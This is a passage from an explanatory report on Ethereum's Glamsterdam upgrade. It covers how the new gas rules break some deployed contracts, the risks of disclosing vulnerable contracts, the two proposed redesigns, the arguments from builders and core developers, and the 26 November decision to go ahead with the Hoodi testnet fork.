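If a contract's developers have left, its users have to act for themselves. The simplest precaution is to withdraw their money before the fork, if the contract allows it. Users can't withdraw early from a contract that pays out on a fixed date next year, for example. Many users also won't hear about the problem, because Ethereum records their account addresses but not their names or email addresses.

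Justin Drake and Antonio Sanso faced a similar difficulty on 6 December, when they warned on the Ethereum Foundation's blog that BN254, a mathematical curve used in some privacy systems, was no longer secure. They advised users of one such system to withdraw their money over the coming weeks without panicking, using one transaction for each deposit, and to expect fake websites and fake offers of recovery. A public warning gives fraudsters a convincing reason to contact frightened users, and a public notice about an unchangeable contract before Glamsterdam would carry the same risk.

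#### What a warning gives away

A list of weak contracts is more useful to attackers for some kinds of fault than for others. The Foundation's public search tool, which shows how a given contract fared in the August replay, is fairly safe because it mostly reveals transactions that will stop working. An attacker gains little from knowing that somebody else's payment will run out of gas. A list of contracts that can be made to record false failures would be much more dangerous, and the agents' message board could have held such a list.

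Repairs can also reveal a fault. Contract code is public, so anyone can compare a project's old contract with its replacement and see what changed. If dozens of other addresses have the same code, the first repair may draw attention to all the others. Ideally, whoever coordinates the disclosure would contact all the owners in a class before any of them acts. That is often impossible when owners are anonymous, so the coordinator has to choose between leaving some contracts exposed and warning everyone in public.

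Rahul Kothari gave the most specific account of the repairs. The three projects with the most severe faults had fixed them or were due to by mid-December, and some projects with medium-severity faults would finish by 10 January. This order makes sense because it starts with the contracts where a mistake would do the most harm. However, some medium-severity faults have no published repair date, and the schedule can't help contracts that have no one to repair them.

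### Keeping, removing or redesigning the rules

Core developers could have avoided many of these repairs by changing the upgrade. But Ethlabs, where one of the two researchers with agents works, urged them to keep both the rules and the Hoodi date while the audits assessed the effects on deployed contracts, EconoTimes reported. The case for this was reasonable, since the test would have produced useful results about larger blocks even if the rules had later changed and Hoodi had needed a second upgrade.

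Removing the disputed EIPs would have protected old contracts most completely, but several developers warned that it could delay Glamsterdam by four to six months. They gave this rough estimate during a debate, and no breakdown of the work behind it has been published.

In 2019, developers removed EIP-1283 from Constantinople and activated the upgrade about six weeks later. EIP-1283 was easier to remove than EIP-8037 would have been because little else depended on it. EIP-8037 changes how clients count gas in every transaction and supports the planned limit of 200 million gas per block. *Protocol Cluster Updates* (Corcoran, Wedderburn and Fredrik, 2026) describes 200 million as a floor. If developers had removed EIP-8037, they would have had to revise the clients, repeat the tests and upgrade Sepolia again, then work out how large a block the network could handle without it.

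#### Two proposals for a redesign

A third possibility was to keep the higher prices but apply them differently. On 10 November, Thompson (2026) reported in *Ethereum Split Over Glamsterdam Gas Compatibility Fixes* that developers were divided between two such proposals, versioned opcodes and separate credits.

An opcode is a single instruction in a contract's compiled code, such as the one that writes to storage. Versioning an opcode generally means keeping its old behaviour for some contracts and adding a new version for others. Ethereum could then apply the old gas costs to old contracts and the new costs to new ones. Old contracts would keep working even if they have a fixed gas limit in their code or rely on running out of gas after a failed call.

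The drawback of versioning is that people could keep creating state at the old price through old contracts. Thompson gives the base cost of creating a contract as 32,000 gas before Glamsterdam and 183,600 after it. A factory that kept the old price would let people deploy contracts for less than a fifth of the new base cost, so developers would have a strong reason to keep using it. Filling a storage slot through an old contract would bring a similar discount. State would then grow faster than planned unless core developers found a way to prevent this, and doing so would break some of the contracts that versioning was meant to protect.

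Separate credits would put returned state gas into its own balance, which a contract couldn't use to keep running. This is meant to address the fault ChainSecurity had described. If a call in the reward contract ran out of gas, the whole transaction would fail, as it does now, and the winner could try again to claim the reward.

But separate credits wouldn't reduce the gas an operation needs. A contract that allows 30,000 gas for an operation that now needs 110,020 would still fail. The proposal would have fixed the worst kind of fault, but it would probably have left most of the 200 classes broken, since the audits found that higher gas costs were the main concern.

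Either redesign would have needed a new specification, changes to seven execution clients and another round of testing. A new way of counting gas could also have introduced security faults that nobody had looked for, because ChainSecurity, Dedaub and the two researchers' agents had been examining a different set of rules.

### The builders' case for compatibility

On the November call, application developers objected most strongly. Jango, an engineer on the project-funding system Juicebox, said that breaking deployed code damages trust in Ethereum's immutability, the promise that a contract will keep behaving as its author wrote it. An engineer from Uniswap, which runs a large exchange made of smart contracts, asked core developers to reconsider EIP-8037.

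Their argument is partly about fairness. Users of an unchangeable contract give up the chance of repairs in exchange for fixed terms. If an upgrade makes the contract unsafe, they lose the fixed terms and still can't get the contract repaired.

Jango also warned about composability, the ability of contracts to use one another as parts. A lending contract may get its prices from an exchange contract and send payments through a third contract. If the upgrade changes how one of them handles a failure, the developers of the others may have to check their own code even if they made no mistake. A count of broken contracts can leave out this work, because many of the contracts that need checking will turn out to be safe.

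EconoTimes reported that one team of application developers ran simulations on Sepolia on 14 November and found four payment-related cases of the problem. In one, a contract delivered an NFT, a unique digital token, even though the payment to the project had failed. This fits the pattern ChainSecurity warned about.

Core developers can reply that Ethereum never promised fixed gas prices. They raised prices in 2019 and 2021, and careful contract authors have known for years that an amount such as 30,000 gas might stop being enough. This is a fair answer to complaints about higher prices, but a weaker one to complaints about returned gas. Until now, a call that ran out of gas could never leave its caller with more gas than the caller had kept back. This was true whatever the prices were, so an author could reasonably have relied on it.

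The builders therefore had a stronger case against one part of EIP-8037 than against the repricing as a whole, and separate credits would have resolved much of it. The builders quoted from the call seem to have wanted a broader commitment that upgrades won't change what deployed code does, which developers would find hard to give. In Svalbard, developers chose a fixed price for new state and agreed to make any later price changes at future hard forks (Ethereum Foundation, 2026), so contract owners may have to go through a similar review again.

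### The core developers' case for scaling

Developers had accepted some risk to old contracts almost a year earlier. According to EtherWorld's *Highlights from the All Core Developers Execution (ACDE) Call #226*, they agreed on a call in December 2025 that failing to address the cost of accessing state would undermine all their other work on scaling. They knew then that EIP-8038 might break existing contracts. They hadn't yet settled on EIP-8037, one of three competing proposals for slowing the growth of state. Developers had thus expected the kind of breakage that the audits attributed to higher prices, even if they didn't know its extent, but the problem with returned gas was newer.

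They also had a safety argument for the higher prices. The Ethereum Foundation's slides for its June meeting warn that raising the block gas limit without repricing would risk denial-of-service attacks as well as unlimited state growth. In such an attack, somebody fills blocks with operations that cost little gas but take nodes a long time to process. Developers set the new prices so that nodes can process about 75 million gas per second. A full block would then take:

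200 / 75 ≈ 2.7 seconds

If an operation cost half as much gas as it should, a block full of it would take 5.3 seconds to process at the higher gas limit, compared with 1.6 seconds at today's limit of 60 million. An underpriced operation that nodes can handle now could therefore make them fall behind once blocks are larger.

Most users would notice the change through their fees. *From 60M to 200M* simulates the first 7,200 blocks after the upgrade, about one day, with twelve assumptions about how many people want to use the network. Validators can change the block gas limit by at most 1/1024 in each block, so it takes about four hours to rise to 200 million. Fees jump at first because transactions need more gas as soon as the new rules begin, while the limit rises gradually. They then fall as blocks get larger and users respond to the price.

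In nine of the twelve scenarios, blocks end up about half full, which is Ethereum's target. The median base fee in those nine ranges from 0.0002 to 0.3928 gwei per unit of gas (a gwei is a billionth of an ETH). The highest figure is almost 2,000 times the lowest, so the simulation can't predict what anyone will pay. It is more useful for showing that the fee market should settle within a day.

Larger blocks won't necessarily save everyone money. Filling an empty storage slot will need about five times as much gas, so it will cost more than it does now unless the price of gas falls by about 80%. An ordinary payment to an existing account will need no more gas than before, so any fall in the gas price will make it cheaper. The amounts are small. At 0.3928 gwei and early December's ETH price of about $1,560, the base fee for filling a slot after the upgrade would be roughly 7 cents.

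Concern about delay also influenced the decision, because Ethereum's later upgrades have to wait for Glamsterdam, including the work to replace cryptography that a quantum computer could break. On 23 November, three days before the decision, Kev Wedderburn wrote on the Ethereum Foundation's blog that AI had recently become a more urgent risk to Ethereum's cryptography, since models were starting to improve on algorithms that had stood for decades. A delay of four to six months would have been easier to accept a few years earlier.

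A later Glamsterdam wouldn't necessarily delay everything else by the same number of months, though, because researchers could keep writing and testing the next set of changes. Van der Wijden had written earlier in the month that work on Hegotá, the upgrade after Glamsterdam, was continuing at full strength during the postponement. But the client teams would have had to divide their time, and they couldn't have activated Hegotá before Glamsterdam.

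### The decision of 26 November

At their 192nd consensus-layer call on 26 November, developers decided that the execution teams would keep EIP-8037 as written and that Hoodi would upgrade on 15 December. EconoTimes' *Ethereum’s Glamsterdam Upgrade Set for Dec. 15 Hoodi Testnet Activation* (2026) adds that the teams also agreed on how nodes should validate the transaction part of a block, another open question before the test. On 1 December, the Foundation confirmed that the upgrade would go ahead without protocol changes.

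Ansgar Dietrichs had argued against prolonging the indecision. Dietrichs wasn't neutral, having co-written EIP-8038 and worked at Ethlabs, which wanted to keep the rules. But the uncertainty was a problem for contract owners as well as for the people behind the EIPs. An owner who repaired a contract in November might have had to repair it again if developers adopted separate credits in January. Owners who expected the rules to change had good reason to wait, but waiting used up time they would need for repairs if the rules stayed the same.

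The decision to keep the gas rules looks defensible on the published figures. Repairs for the most severe known faults were finished or on the way, the estimated exposure was small, and the alternatives would have taken months. More time would mainly have helped owners who were able to act. Another half a year under the same plan would have done little for abandoned contracts, which only different rules could protect. Developers in effect decided that the harm to those contracts was small enough to accept.

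That judgement depends on the estimate of exposed money, which could be too low. EconoTimes noted that the review didn't cover every project or all the code that interacts with Ethereum. A single overlooked contract could hold more exposed money than the whole estimate.

No published account of the decision mentions the message board or credits the two researchers' agents with influencing the decision. The only link to AI that the accounts support is the use of AI-assisted audits by ChainSecurity and Dedaub, which supplied the count of affected classes. The agents' results may have reached developers privately, since one researcher works at the Foundation and the other at Ethlabs, but there is no public evidence that they did.

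The current schedule leaves little room for late repairs:

| Date | Planned step |
|---|---|
| By mid-December 2026 | Remaining repairs to the three projects with the most severe faults |
| 15 December 2026 | Hoodi adopts Glamsterdam and raises its block gas limit to 200 million |
| By 10 January 2027 | Repairs to some projects with medium-severity faults |
| Mid-January 2027 | Earliest possible mainnet upgrade |

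The mid-January date comes from Basis Desk's *Ethereum Devs Set Glamsterdam Hoodi Fork for Dec. 15* (2026). This article is also AI-generated and contains at least one error, listing the execution client Nethermind among the consensus teams. Mid-January is best read as the earliest likely date for mainnet. The Foundation hasn't announced a mainnet date, and as of 6 December its blog had no further news about Glamsterdam. If developers choose mid-January, a project that finishes its repair on 10 January will have only a few days to find out whether it works.
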